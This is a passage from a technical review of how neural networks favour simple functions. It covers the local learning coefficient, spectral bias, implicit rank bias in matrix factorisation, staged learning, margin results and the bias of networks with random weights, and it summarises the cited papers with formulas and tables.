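$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\quad\text{as }\varepsilon\to 0,$$

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is roughly the number of extra bits one needs to specify the weights each time the tolerated error halves. A lower value means a simpler solution.

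Lau and colleagues illustrate λ with two losses that depend on two weights. For *w*₁² + *w*₂², the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to the tolerance ε, so λ = 1. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and λ is only 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 16 shrinks the first region 16-fold, so it takes four more bits to specify, but only halves the second, which takes one more bit. In an ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters, where each setting gives different predictions, λ is always *d*/2. Neural networks can have lower values because many changes to the weights don't change the function.

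To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues take noisy gradient steps that stay close to *w*\* and record the average loss along the way. With *n* training examples and training loss *L*ₙ, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The coefficient λ is low if the loss barely rises as the weights move. Its estimator has been applied to linear networks with up to 100 million weights and to image and language models. Unlike the weight norm, λ provably stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how the weights are written.

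The exponent λ leaves out the constant *c*. Multiplying the first loss by 100 makes the low-loss region 100 times smaller at every tolerance, but λ is still 1. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume itself from a small number of samples. Its method can also measure closeness by the change in the network's predictions instead of the loss, so it works for networks that are not at a minimum.

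Both quantities describe the region around one setting of the weights. The total volume of a function also includes distant settings that compute the same function, such as those with the hidden units in a different order. λ also depends on the data. If no input in the data set activates a certain ReLU unit, that unit's incoming weights can change slightly without affecting the loss, but with other inputs the same weights might affect it.

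### The order of the data statistics

The complexity of the data statistics that a network relies on can be measured by their order. A first-order statistic is an average, such as the mean brightness of each pixel in pictures of ships. Second-order statistics describe how pairs of input variables vary together, and higher orders involve three or more variables. *Quantifying modern inductive biases for deep learning*, a review of definitions of simplicity, summarises the corresponding bias as a tendency to use means and covariances before higher-order statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) uses "simple" in this sense. One can test for this bias by generating artificial inputs that share only the means and covariances of a class, and checking whether a trained network still assigns them to that class.

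When all seven-bit inputs are equally likely, this measure is closely related to degree. Each bit averages 0.3125 over the inputs where majority outputs +1 and −0.3125 over the others, so the means alone carry information about the class. For parity, every statistic that involves six bits or fewer is the same in both classes, and only the product of all seven bits tells them apart.

The relation does not hold when the inputs are not equally likely. If the last six bits were 0 in every training example, parity would equal the first bit on those examples, and a first-order statistic would be enough to predict it. Parity would still have an average sensitivity of 7 over all 128 inputs.

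## Proofs about frequency, rank and the number of active units

Researchers have proved that training favours low frequency, low rank and few effective units, but each proof applies to a different simplified network. Most of them replace SGD with gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the whole training set in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights θ then move smoothly down the slope of the loss *L*:

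$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta).$$

Gradient flow leaves out the randomness of small batches and the effects of large steps, so these proofs cannot show whether either adds a bias of its own.

### Why low frequencies come first in the kernel regime

In the kernel regime a network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights, and one can solve its training exactly. Let *r*ᵢ be the network's output on training example *i* minus the target, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Write *g*ᵢ for the gradient of the output on example *i*, taken at the initial weights. Gradient flow then moves the weights by

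$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_j r_j\,g_j.$$

In the linear approximation, a small change Δ in the weights changes the output on example *i* by *g*ᵢ·Δ. The errors therefore follow

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=-\sum_j K_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad K_{ij}=g_i\cdot g_j.$$

The matrix *K* is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry *K*ᵢⱼ measures how much a correction on example *j* changes the output on example *i*. The gradients *g* stay fixed in this regime, so *K* does too.

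An eigenvector of *K* is a pattern of errors that *K* only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue λ. Any set of errors is a sum of such patterns. If *c*ₖ is the amount of pattern *k* in the errors, then

$$\frac{dc_k}{dt}=-\lambda_k c_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_k(t)=c_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}.$$

For gradient descent with a small learning rate η, *t* is η times the number of steps. Each pattern shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. Training favours low frequencies only if slowly varying patterns have the large eigenvalues, which depends on the architecture and the data.

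Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training splits up in this way along the kernel's eigenfunctions, which extend the eigenvectors from the training examples to all inputs. They also showed that when the inputs cover a sphere evenly, eigenfunctions that vary more slowly are easier to learn.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly around a circle. Their network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and only the first layer trains. The kernel between two inputs depends only on the angle between them, so its eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. For frequencies *k* of 2 or more, the eigenvalues are

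$$\lambda_k=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\pi^2k^2} & k\ \text{odd}\\[2ex]\dfrac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2} & k\ \text{even.}\end{cases}$$

Both shrink as 1/*k*², so the learning time grows as the square of the frequency. The table gives the learning times for three waves. The unit of time depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, but the ratios between the times do not.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Time until 5% of the error remains | Error remaining at time 740 |
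|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 13 | Practically none |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 740 | 5% |
| 15 | 0.00045 | 6,650 | 72% |

To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time and counted the steps until 5% of the error remained. The number of steps grew as *k*^1.94 for both a two-layer network and a network with five hidden layers, and as *k*^2.11 for a network with ten hidden layers and skip connections. For inputs on a sphere in three dimensions, the theory predicts an exponent of about 3, and the measured exponents were between 2.74 and 3.13. In general, the exponent is roughly the number of input coordinates. With ten coordinates, doubling a high frequency would multiply the learning time by about a thousand.

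The theorem requires a width that grows at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of examples, which is about 10²¹ units for the 1,001 points on the circle. The networks in these experiments had between 256 and 16,000 units per layer. The prediction therefore holds at widths far below those the theorem covers, at least for single waves on circles and spheres.

The calculation also shows an exception when the units have no bias terms (the adjustable constants that shift their thresholds). The eigenvalue is then exactly zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards, so the network can learn cos 4θ but not cos 3θ. Gradient descent is the same with or without bias terms, so the preference for low frequencies comes from the architecture as much as from the optimiser.

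In the kernel regime, learning time depends on frequency rather than description length. In the table, cos 15θ takes nine times as long to learn as cos 5θ, although the two formulas are practically the same length. The proof cannot compare frequency with rank or effective units in the same way, because the weights hardly move from their random starting values.

### From the order of learning to the final function

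The exponential law describes the order in which errors disappear. If training continues long enough, they all do, so the law alone does not explain why the finished network predicts well on new inputs. That requires a statement about the function between the training points. A network in the kernel regime that starts with zero output ends at the exact fit with the smallest value of

$$\sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

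where *a*ₖ is the amount of wave *k* in the function. The reason is the same as for linear models, where SGD from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. On the circle 1/λₖ grows as *k*², so among all exact fits the network settles on one with little high-frequency content. Basri and colleagues give a matching bound on the error for new inputs. For a pure wave it is proportional to *k*/√*n*, so a wave of twice the frequency needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

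In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) studied the order of learning in a network outside the theorem's conditions. They trained a six-layer ReLU network, with 256 units per layer, on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves that oscillate 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 times between 0 and 1. During training they recorded how much of each wave the network's output contained. The slow waves appeared first when all ten had the same amplitude, and also when the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so the network was not simply learning the largest component first.

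Rahaman and colleagues explain why networks learn low frequencies first without using the kernel regime. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the product of the layers' weight norms limits how steep the pieces can be. High-frequency waves require steep pieces, and the norms grow only gradually during training. Rahaman and colleagues observed the norms rising as the network fitted the higher frequencies. However, the argument only sets an upper limit on the high-frequency components, which does not prove that training fits the lower frequencies first.

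They trained a network on a similar target, moved its weights a fixed distance in each of 100 random directions, and measured how much of each wave remained on average. The high-frequency waves deteriorated much more than the low-frequency ones. This suggests that weights which produce high frequencies occupy a small volume of weight space, so the frequency and volume definitions of simplicity may agree for this target.

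Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits after adding a wave to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise raised the network's lowest validation error, measured on held-out images with clean labels. High-frequency noise hardly changed this minimum, because the network fitted the digits before the noise. But as training continued, the network learned the noise too and the validation error rose again, so in this experiment the bias toward low frequencies helped only if training stopped early.

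### Uneven data

Real data do not cover the input space evenly. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, repeated the calculation for a circle on which some arcs contain more training points than others. On an arc where the density of points *p* is constant, an eigenfunction *f* with eigenvalue λ obeys

$$f''(x)=-\frac{p}{\pi\lambda}\,f(x).$$

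This is the equation of a wave whose frequency is proportional to √*p*. An eigenfunction therefore oscillates twice as fast on an arc with four times the density, although it has a single eigenvalue and so a single learning time. A wave of constant frequency *k* around the whole circle takes time proportional to *k*²/*p*\* to learn, where *p*\* is the lowest density on the circle.

As a result, a network can learn fast waves where data are dense before it learns slow ones where data are sparse. In a demonstration by Basri and colleagues, the network needed 40 epochs (passes through the training set) to fit the slow part of the target in the sparse region. By then it had fitted most of the fast part in the dense region. If the fast part were noise, stopping early enough to avoid fitting it in the dense region would leave the slow part poorly fitted in the sparse region.

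The derivation assumes that the density is constant on each arc. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves frequency bias for non-uniform data with a different method, replacing integrals over the input space with weighted sums over the data points. Low frequency in these results means slow variation relative to the spacing of the data. The shape of the data also matters, because a function can oscillate rapidly along a winding curve and still vary slowly in the space around it. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies became easier to learn when the inputs lay on a more complicated curve or surface. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so these theorems do not specify which functions of photographs count as low-frequency.

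### Rank against norm

Once the weights move far from their starting values, *K* changes during training and the exponential law no longer applies. The simplest case with a full mathematical treatment is matrix factorisation, in which a linear network is trained to recover an unknown matrix from a few of its entries or a few weighted sums of them. Many matrices fit the observations, so the one that training finds shows which kind of solution it favours.

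Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, wrote the unknown matrix as *X* = *UU*ᵀ and ran gradient descent on *U*, which they made large enough for *X* to have any rank. In one experiment, the matrix was 50 × 50 with rank 2, and training used only 300 measurements, although a symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries. Training from small initial weights recovered the matrix well. The bias comes from writing the matrix as a product, because gradient descent on the entries of *X* itself does not do this. When the observations are single entries, it leaves every unobserved entry at its starting value.

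The solutions also had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Minimising this norm favours matrices with many zero singular values, just as minimising the L1 norm favours many zero coefficients. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow from infinitely small initial weights always reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order in which two of them are multiplied doesn't change the result. The proof does not cover matrix completion, where each measurement is a single entry, because such measurements generally do not commute.

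Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested the conjecture that training finds the solution with the lowest nuclear norm. When a network sees many entries of a low-rank matrix, that solution is also the one with the lowest rank, so recovering the matrix doesn't show which of the two properties training favors. They therefore reduced the number of observed entries in 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 until the two solutions differed. Training then produced matrices with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the conjecture predicts. The effect was stronger when the network was a product of three or four matrices than when it was a product of two.

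They also derived how fast each singular value σ grows in a product of *N* matrices:

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=N\,\sigma^{\,2-2/N}\times(\text{pull}),$$

where the pull is how strongly the loss would fall if that singular value increased. With *N* = 1 the size of σ makes no difference. With *N* = 2 and the same pull, a singular value of 0.1 grows ten times as fast as one of 0.01, and with *N* = 3 about 22 times as fast. Large singular values pull ahead while small ones stay near zero, which gives a matrix of low effective rank.

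### A matrix that separates rank from every norm

These results counted against the nuclear norm but left open whether some other norm might fit. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled out all of them with a single 2 × 2 matrix. Three of its entries are known and the fourth, *w*, is free:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} w & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

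The two singular values of this matrix multiply to 1 and differ by |*w*|. As *w* grows, one increases without limit and the other approaches zero.

| Free entry *w* | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

A learner that minimised the nuclear norm would choose *w* = 0. Another norm might be smallest at a different value, but every norm becomes infinite as *w* does, so minimising any of them keeps *w* within some finite range. A learner that minimised effective rank would make *w* as large as possible. Minimising ordinary rank would not favour any value of *w*, because the rank is always 2.

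The determinant decides what training does. During training all four entries of the product matrix can vary, and the determinant is *W*₁₁*W*₂₂ − *W*₁₂*W*₂₁. By the growth law above, a singular value slows down at least in proportion to its size as it approaches zero, so it never reaches zero in finite time. The determinant could change sign only by passing through zero, where a singular value would also be zero. If it is positive at the start, it therefore stays positive, and

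$$W_{11}W_{22}>W_{12}W_{21}$$

throughout training. To fit the data, the right-hand side must approach 1 and *W*₂₂ must approach 0. The free entry *W*₁₁ then has to grow without limit. By the time *W*₂₂ has fallen to 0.01, *W*₁₁ is above about 100. Razin and Cohen prove that every norm grows at least in proportion to one over the square root of the loss, apart from a constant, while the effective rank approaches its minimum of 1.

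Shrinking the initial weights does not weaken the case against norms, because multiplying a matrix by a positive number does not change the sign of its determinant. With the usual random initial weights, the determinant is positive half the time, because flipping the signs in one row flips the determinant's sign and gives an equally likely matrix. The theorem does not cover the other half. It also assumes gradient flow and balanced initial weights, a condition on neighbouring layers that small random weights approximately satisfy. The proof that the loss converges to zero covers only products of two matrices that start from a multiple of the identity. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent at several depths, the free entry grew as the loss fell.

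The unlimited growth depends on the known diagonal entry being exactly 0. If the entry is small but non-zero, the norms can stay finite but still end far above their minimum. The theorem shows which measure training lowers, but whether a low value of that measure helps depends on the matrix being recovered. The theorem gives no reason to think that an enormous value is a good guess for the missing entry.

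*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the norms stay finite. It fixes six entries of a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix at values of 1 or 100. Multiplying the column (1, 100, 1, 100) by its own transpose gives a rank-1 matrix that fits all six entries and has a nuclear norm of 20,002. Another exact fit has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400. Gradient flow from infinitely small weights reaches the rank-1 matrix, even though its nuclear norm is about 50 times larger.

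### Learning one direction at a time

Li and colleagues also explain how training finds low-rank matrices. While *U* is tiny, the loss is almost a linear function of *UU*ᵀ, so each direction in *U* grows exponentially at its own rate. The fastest-growing direction soon becomes much larger than the others, which makes the product close to rank 1. Training then approaches a local minimum of the loss among rank-1 matrices. If this matrix does not fit the data exactly, the direction that would lower the loss fastest starts to grow, and the rank rises to 2. The process repeats until the fit is exact.

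The stages are easiest to see when the network observes the whole matrix. If *UU*ᵀ starts as α times the identity and the target has eigenvalue μ in some direction, the learned value in that direction is

$$\sigma(t)=\frac{\alpha\mu}{\alpha+(\mu-\alpha)e^{-2\mu t}}.$$

When the target has eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the learned eigenvalues reach half their final size at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9, and each rise is nearly complete before the next begins. With α = 0.1, the times are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.1, so the rises overlap and the intermediate matrices are no longer close to low rank.

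The theory needs very small initial weights, which practical networks may not have. Li and colleagues show that products of three or more matrices depend much less on the initial scale, which makes the mechanism more plausible for deep networks. Their analysis of the later stages also requires technical conditions, such as a single fastest direction at each stage.

All the networks in this debate are linear, so every function they compute has degree 1, and degree cannot distinguish one solution from another. Low-rank matrices with no other pattern take fewer numbers to write down than high-rank ones, so most of the results would also fit a preference for short descriptions. The debate does separate rank from norm. In every case where Razin and Cohen or Li and colleagues proved that the two conflict, training favored low rank over low norm.

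### Effective units in nonlinear networks

Rank describes a linear map, and most networks are not linear. The theory of effective units by Zhang and colleagues extends learning in stages to other architectures. It treats a layer as a sum over units,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{H}v_i\,\phi(x;u_i),$$

where *u*ᵢ holds the weights into unit *i*, φ is what the unit computes and *v*ᵢ holds the weights out of it. Deeper networks may have further layers before and after the sum.

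The argument begins with fixed points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero. Suppose that a network with two units has reached the best fit that two units allow. If we add a copy of the second unit and divide that unit's outgoing weights between the two copies, the network still computes the same function. Each gradient in the larger network is equal or proportional to one in the smaller network, so they are all still zero. Every fixed point of a narrow network therefore reappears inside every wider network of the same type. The wider network could usually fit the data better, so the point is typically a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. Gradient flow slows down near a saddle, which produces a plateau in the loss curve.

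The next step concerns the routes between saddles. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. The weight settings with this property form an invariant manifold, which gradient flow cannot leave once inside. On this manifold, the network can compute only what a network with one fewer unit could. Other kinds of redundancy persist too, depending on φ. A unit with zero weights stays at zero if its output is then zero. Two ReLU units whose weights are positive multiples of each other stay that way. In a linear network, any linear dependence among the units' weights persists.

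These redundancies turn four apparently different measures into one count, the number of units left after removing the redundant ones.

| Network | What one unit adds | When a unit is redundant | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A map of rank 1 | Its weights are a combination of other units' weights | Rank |
| ReLU with one input | A line with one kink | Its weights are a positive multiple of another unit's | Kinks |
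| Convolutional | The response of one kernel | As for linear or ReLU units | Kernels |
| Linear self-attention | The output of one head | Its weights are zero | Heads |

Linear self-attention is a simplified form of the attention layer in transformers, without the softmax function that normally turns the scores into proportions.

Saddles and manifolds exist for any data and initial weights, but training passes along them only if some weights grow much faster than others. Zhang and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

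In linear networks the data cause the difference. Near zero, the weights of every unit grow exponentially along the directions in which inputs and outputs correlate, at rates *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the singular values of the correlation matrix. If the initial weights have size ε, the leading direction reaches a size of about 1 at time ln(1/ε)/*s*₁. By then the next direction has grown only to about

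$$\varepsilon\,e^{s_2t}=\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}.$$

With ε = 0.0001 and *s*₂ half of *s*₁, this is 0.01, and the weights of all units point almost entirely in one direction. If *s*₂ is 90% of *s*₁, the value is 0.4, and the stages overlap. When all the singular values are equal, the network goes from rank 0 to full rank in one step. This happens when a linear network learns to copy inputs that vary equally in every direction. Its target is the identity matrix, which has a short description but the highest possible rank.

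In networks where φ is quadratic in the weights, the initial weights cause the difference. A unit's growth rate then increases with its own size, roughly as *dv*/*dt* = *v*². The solution is

$$v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}.$$

A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that starts at 0.009 has reached only 0.083. If both start ten times smaller, the second is still below 0.01 when the first reaches 1. One unit therefore accounts for almost all the learning until the next plateau. Linear self-attention belongs to this group, so it learns its heads one at a time even when the data favour no direction.

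Zhang and colleagues used simulations to test the two mechanisms' different predictions. Adding units made little difference to linear networks, but adding heads to linear self-attention shortened its plateaus, because the largest initial values then lie closer together. Equal singular values removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in self-attention. Large random initial weights weakened the stages in both, but large low-rank initial weights did not, which suggests that staged learning requires a start near an invariant manifold rather than small weights as such.

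### How far the count of units reaches

The results on fixed points and manifolds hold for deep networks, but the analysis of growth rates covers only two-layer linear and quadratic networks. For ReLU and deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues rely on simulations and conjecture. The extension can fail for networks of tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. Their weights also become nearly rank 1 early in training, but a rank-1 matrix does not define an invariant manifold for these units, so training need not pass from saddle to saddle. Stepwise learning also depends on the optimiser, and it disappears with Muon, which evens out the singular values of each update.

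Frequency and the number of effective units can rank functions differently. A triangular spike on a line has three kinks however narrow it is, but its frequencies increase as it narrows. The kernel-regime proof therefore implies that narrower spikes take longer to learn, although the unit count is the same for all of them. Parity is a sharper example, because a few ReLU units can compute it even though its frequency is the highest possible. The proofs do not establish which measure better predicts learning when the two disagree, because the frequency theorems concern weights that barely move and the growth theorems exclude ReLU units. Gradient descent also may not find the small network that computes parity. Leap complexity, which measures how many new input bits a network must discover at once, is meant to capture this difficulty.

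### Simplicity against margin

The conflict between norm and simplicity also arises in classification, where the norm appears as a margin. Let the labels *y*ᵢ be +1 and −1, and let the sign of the network's output be its prediction. For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, the normalised margin is

$$\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i\,y_i f(x_i;\theta)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator measures how clearly the network classifies its least certain training example. Doubling all the weights multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the margin stays the same. Among networks whose output is at least 1 on the correct side for every training example, the one with the smallest weight norm has the largest margin. Many generalisation bounds improve as the margin grows, so it would help if training maximised it.

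Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, examined this hope for data that a straight boundary can separate. Their networks use leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. Earlier work had proved that the weights of such networks approach a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximal margin. But several directions can meet those conditions, and some give curved boundaries and smaller margins.

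A data set is symmetric if, for every input *x*, it also contains −*x* with the opposite label. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for such data, the classifier with the largest margin is linear, and that gradient flow from small enough initial weights finds it. While the weights are tiny, every unit turns towards the average of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ or directly away from it, so the network behaves as if it had two units, whatever its width. The proof works with probability 1 − 2^−(*m*−1) for a network of *m* units, or 99.8% for ten units. Because the same classifier is linear and has the largest margin, this result cannot show whether training favours linearity or a large margin.

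Adding three examples separates them. One lies far from the boundary, perpendicular to it, and draws the units towards that direction. The other two have the same label and lie close to the boundary but far apart, so a straight boundary leaves them only a small margin. A network could obtain a larger margin by bending the boundary around them. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for any linearly separable data set, one can choose three such examples so that gradient flow still ends with a straight boundary. A single unit can compute the final classifier, but the classifier's margin is smaller than the largest the network could achieve.

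As in the 2 × 2 matrix, training leads to the simpler solution instead of minimizing the norm. The sign of the initial determinant causes this for the matrix, while in classification the cause is the early phase of training, which aligns the weights before the network has fitted the data. The classification result also requires gradient flow and very small initial weights, and how small they must be depends on the random draw. Both classification theorems assume that a straight boundary fits the training set perfectly, so they cannot be used to compare two solutions that both need curved boundaries, which is the usual situation with photographs.

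## Networks with random weights, and what training adds to them

Drawing a network's weights at random many times shows which functions are most likely under its prior. These draws involve no training, so any bias in them comes from the architecture and the distribution of the weights. Comparing trained networks with random networks that fit the same data can show what training adds.

### Sampling functions of seven bits

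In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew 100 million settings of the weights for a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. For each setting, they recorded the network's outputs on all 128 inputs as a string of bits, and counted how often each string appeared. The network can also compute complicated functions. When they trained it on 1,000 random tables, it fitted every one perfectly.

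The functions' probabilities differed by many orders of magnitude, and the common ones appeared repeatedly in the sample. If all 2^128 functions had been equally likely, the chance of any function appearing twice would have been less than 1 in 10²². Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted each function's probability against the Lempel-Ziv complexity of its string, and found that probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose.

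The same correlation held for several other measures, including the entropy of the string (which depends only on how many 1s it contains), the length of the shortest Boolean formula, and the critical sample ratio. The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs that have a differently classified input close by, and it is related to sensitivity. The experiment therefore shows a strong bias in the prior but does not single out description length as the measure behind it.

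### Why complex functions must be rare

The theory behind the plot is a bound on the probability of a function *f*:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here *K̃* is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants *a* and *b* depend on the network and the stand-in but not on *f*. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted *a* ≈ 0.38 and *b* ≈ 0 for Lempel-Ziv complexity. With these values, a function with a complexity of 70 has a probability of at most about 1 in 100 million, the smallest probability their sample could detect.

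The ideal version of the bound, with Kolmogorov complexity *K* itself, follows from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could in principle calculate the probability of every function. They could then build a code that gives *f* a codeword of about −log₂ *P*(*f*) bits. A description of the architecture and the distribution, followed by this codeword, specifies *f* completely. The shortest description of *f* cannot be longer than that, so

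$$K(f)\le -\log_2 P(f)+c,$$

where *c* is the length of the description of the architecture and the distribution, apart from small overheads. Rearranging gives *P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*K*(*f*)+*c*).

The constant can make the bound uninformative for small functions. A program that describes a network and its weight distribution may well take more than 128 bits, in which case the bound does not limit any function of seven bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the practical version, with a fitted *a* and *b*, is not fully rigorous for short strings. The evidence for it is empirical and comes from this network and many other systems that turn random inputs into outputs.

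The bound is also only an upper limit on a function's probability, so it doesn't guarantee that simple functions are likely. In the original theorem, by Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, a general-purpose computer runs random bits as a program. A given program of *k* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*k*), so any output with a short program is fairly likely. A network does not run its weights as a program, so a function with a short program may need weights that almost never come up.

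The plot cannot show such functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that a function drawn at random usually lies close to the bound, but this applies only to functions that appear in the sample. A simple function with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ would not appear among 100 million draws.

### Short programs that random weights rarely compute

Copying the input is about the simplest task possible, and its Python program is just `x`. Consider a single layer with seven inputs, each +1 or −1, and seven outputs, each the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. The first output always copies the first input only if its weight on that input is positive and larger than the sum of the absolute values of its other six weights. If the weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, this happens with probability 1/(2 × 7!), or 1 in 10,080. All seven outputs must meet the corresponding condition, so the layer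 copies its input about once in 10²⁸ draws, or 93 bits. For 20 inputs and outputs, the figure rises to about 1,240 bits, while the program stays the same length.

Palindromes give a similar result for a single output. The program `x==x[::-1]` checks whether a string of any length reads the same in both directions, and it takes 80 bits. For 20-bit inputs, a network can do this with two ReLU units that add up

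$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10}2^{i-1}\,(x_i-x_{21-i}).$$

The sum *s* is zero only for palindromes. One unit computes ReLU(*s*) and the other ReLU(−*s*), so their total is zero for palindromes and at least 1 otherwise. The weights range from −512 to 512, and small errors in them add up, so each must be accurate to a few hundredths. At about 14 bits per weight, the 20 weights into one unit take about 280 bits to specify. The 80-bit program therefore does not guarantee that the function has a large volume. The volume may not be tiny, though, because other weight settings may compute the same function with less precision.

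A function with a short DNF formula has a guaranteed minimum probability under random weights. Take a network in which each hidden unit computes an AND of some inputs or their negations, and the output is 1 if any connected unit is active. Each weight into a unit is 1, −1 or 0, for "this bit", "not this bit" or "ignore this bit". A function whose formula has *T* terms needs *T* units. If the other units are disconnected from the output, their incoming weights don't affect the function. With seven inputs, each extra term fixes seven more weights, which have 3⁷ = 2,187 possible settings, so the guaranteed minimum probability falls by about 11 bits per term.

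The weight norm also rises with the length of the formula. Excluding thresholds, the sum of squared weights in the connected units is the number of terms plus the total number of bits in them. It is 2 for the single-bit function, 175 for majority and 512 for parity. If the weights came from a normal distribution centred on zero instead, small weights would be more probable than large ones, which would further favour short formulas.

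In this network, any function with a short formula is fairly likely, and any function whose shortest program is long is rare. The 20-bit palindrome function has a short program, but its formula needs 1,024 terms, so its probability doesn't follow from either argument.

### Unbalanced outputs

A simpler reading of the same samples is that random networks tend to give the same answer to most inputs. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) reported that networks on Boolean inputs favour functions whose outputs have low entropy, meaning that nearly all of them are 0 or nearly all are 1. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work.

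One can prove this for a single unit that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of seven bits (0 or 1) is positive. Fix the sizes of the weights and let only their signs vary, which gives 128 equally likely sign patterns. Let *N* be the set of bits with negative weights, and let the total of any set of bits be the sum of its weights' sizes. For each input, take the set of bits that equal 1, then remove the bits of *N* that are in it and add those that are not. The weighted sum is positive exactly when the resulting set has a larger total than *N*. Each of the 128 inputs gives a different set, so the number of inputs with output 1 is the number of sets whose total exceeds that of *N*. Across the 128 possible choices of *N*, this number takes every value from 0 to 127 exactly once.

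The unit is therefore as likely to output 1 on none of the inputs as on exactly 64 of them. A table filled by coin tosses has a 1 in 2^128 chance of containing no 1s.

Unbalanced strings are also easy to compress, so a preference for them would produce some, but not all, of the correlation with Lempel-Ziv complexity. About 2^124 tables contain exactly 64 ones, but a single unit, even with an adjustable threshold, can compute only about 8.4 billion (2^33) functions of seven bits. The single-bit function, majority and parity also have the same entropy, because each outputs 1 on exactly 64 inputs.

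### Frequency depends on the architecture

Teney and colleagues asked whether the bias is a general property of neural networks. They drew random weights for fully connected networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid, and measured the output's average frequency, the average degree of its polynomial expansion, and its Lempel-Ziv complexity.

Nearly all the ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, and adding layers or enlarging the weights did not change this. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, more layers and larger weights both raised the frequency sharply. Residual connections and layer normalisation reduced complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a fixed mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying units' outputs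 together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Width had no effect.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its hidden units are sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set the amount of each wave. With random weights, it produces something like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless for prediction. A bias towards low frequencies is thus a property of particular components. Researchers may have adopted these components because they suit real data.

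The three measures rose and fell together across these architectures, so the experiment does not separate frequency from compressibility. Teney and colleagues add that networks with different kinds of units produce visibly different patterns that none of the measures captures.

Language models show a related bias before training. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights are more likely to generate sequences of low complexity. Teney and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2, giving it random weights and one random token, then letting it generate 100 more by always choosing the most probable next token. Across 1,000 runs, the sequences were relatively compressible. Replacing the model's standard units with tanh or sine units made the sequences more complex, while ReLU units made them simpler.

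Always choosing the most probable token does not by itself force repetition within 100 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and if a random table determined each token from the previous one, about nine in ten runs of that length would contain no repeat. The low complexity of the untrained model's text therefore reflects the architecture, but it does not show that the model would learn short rules from data.

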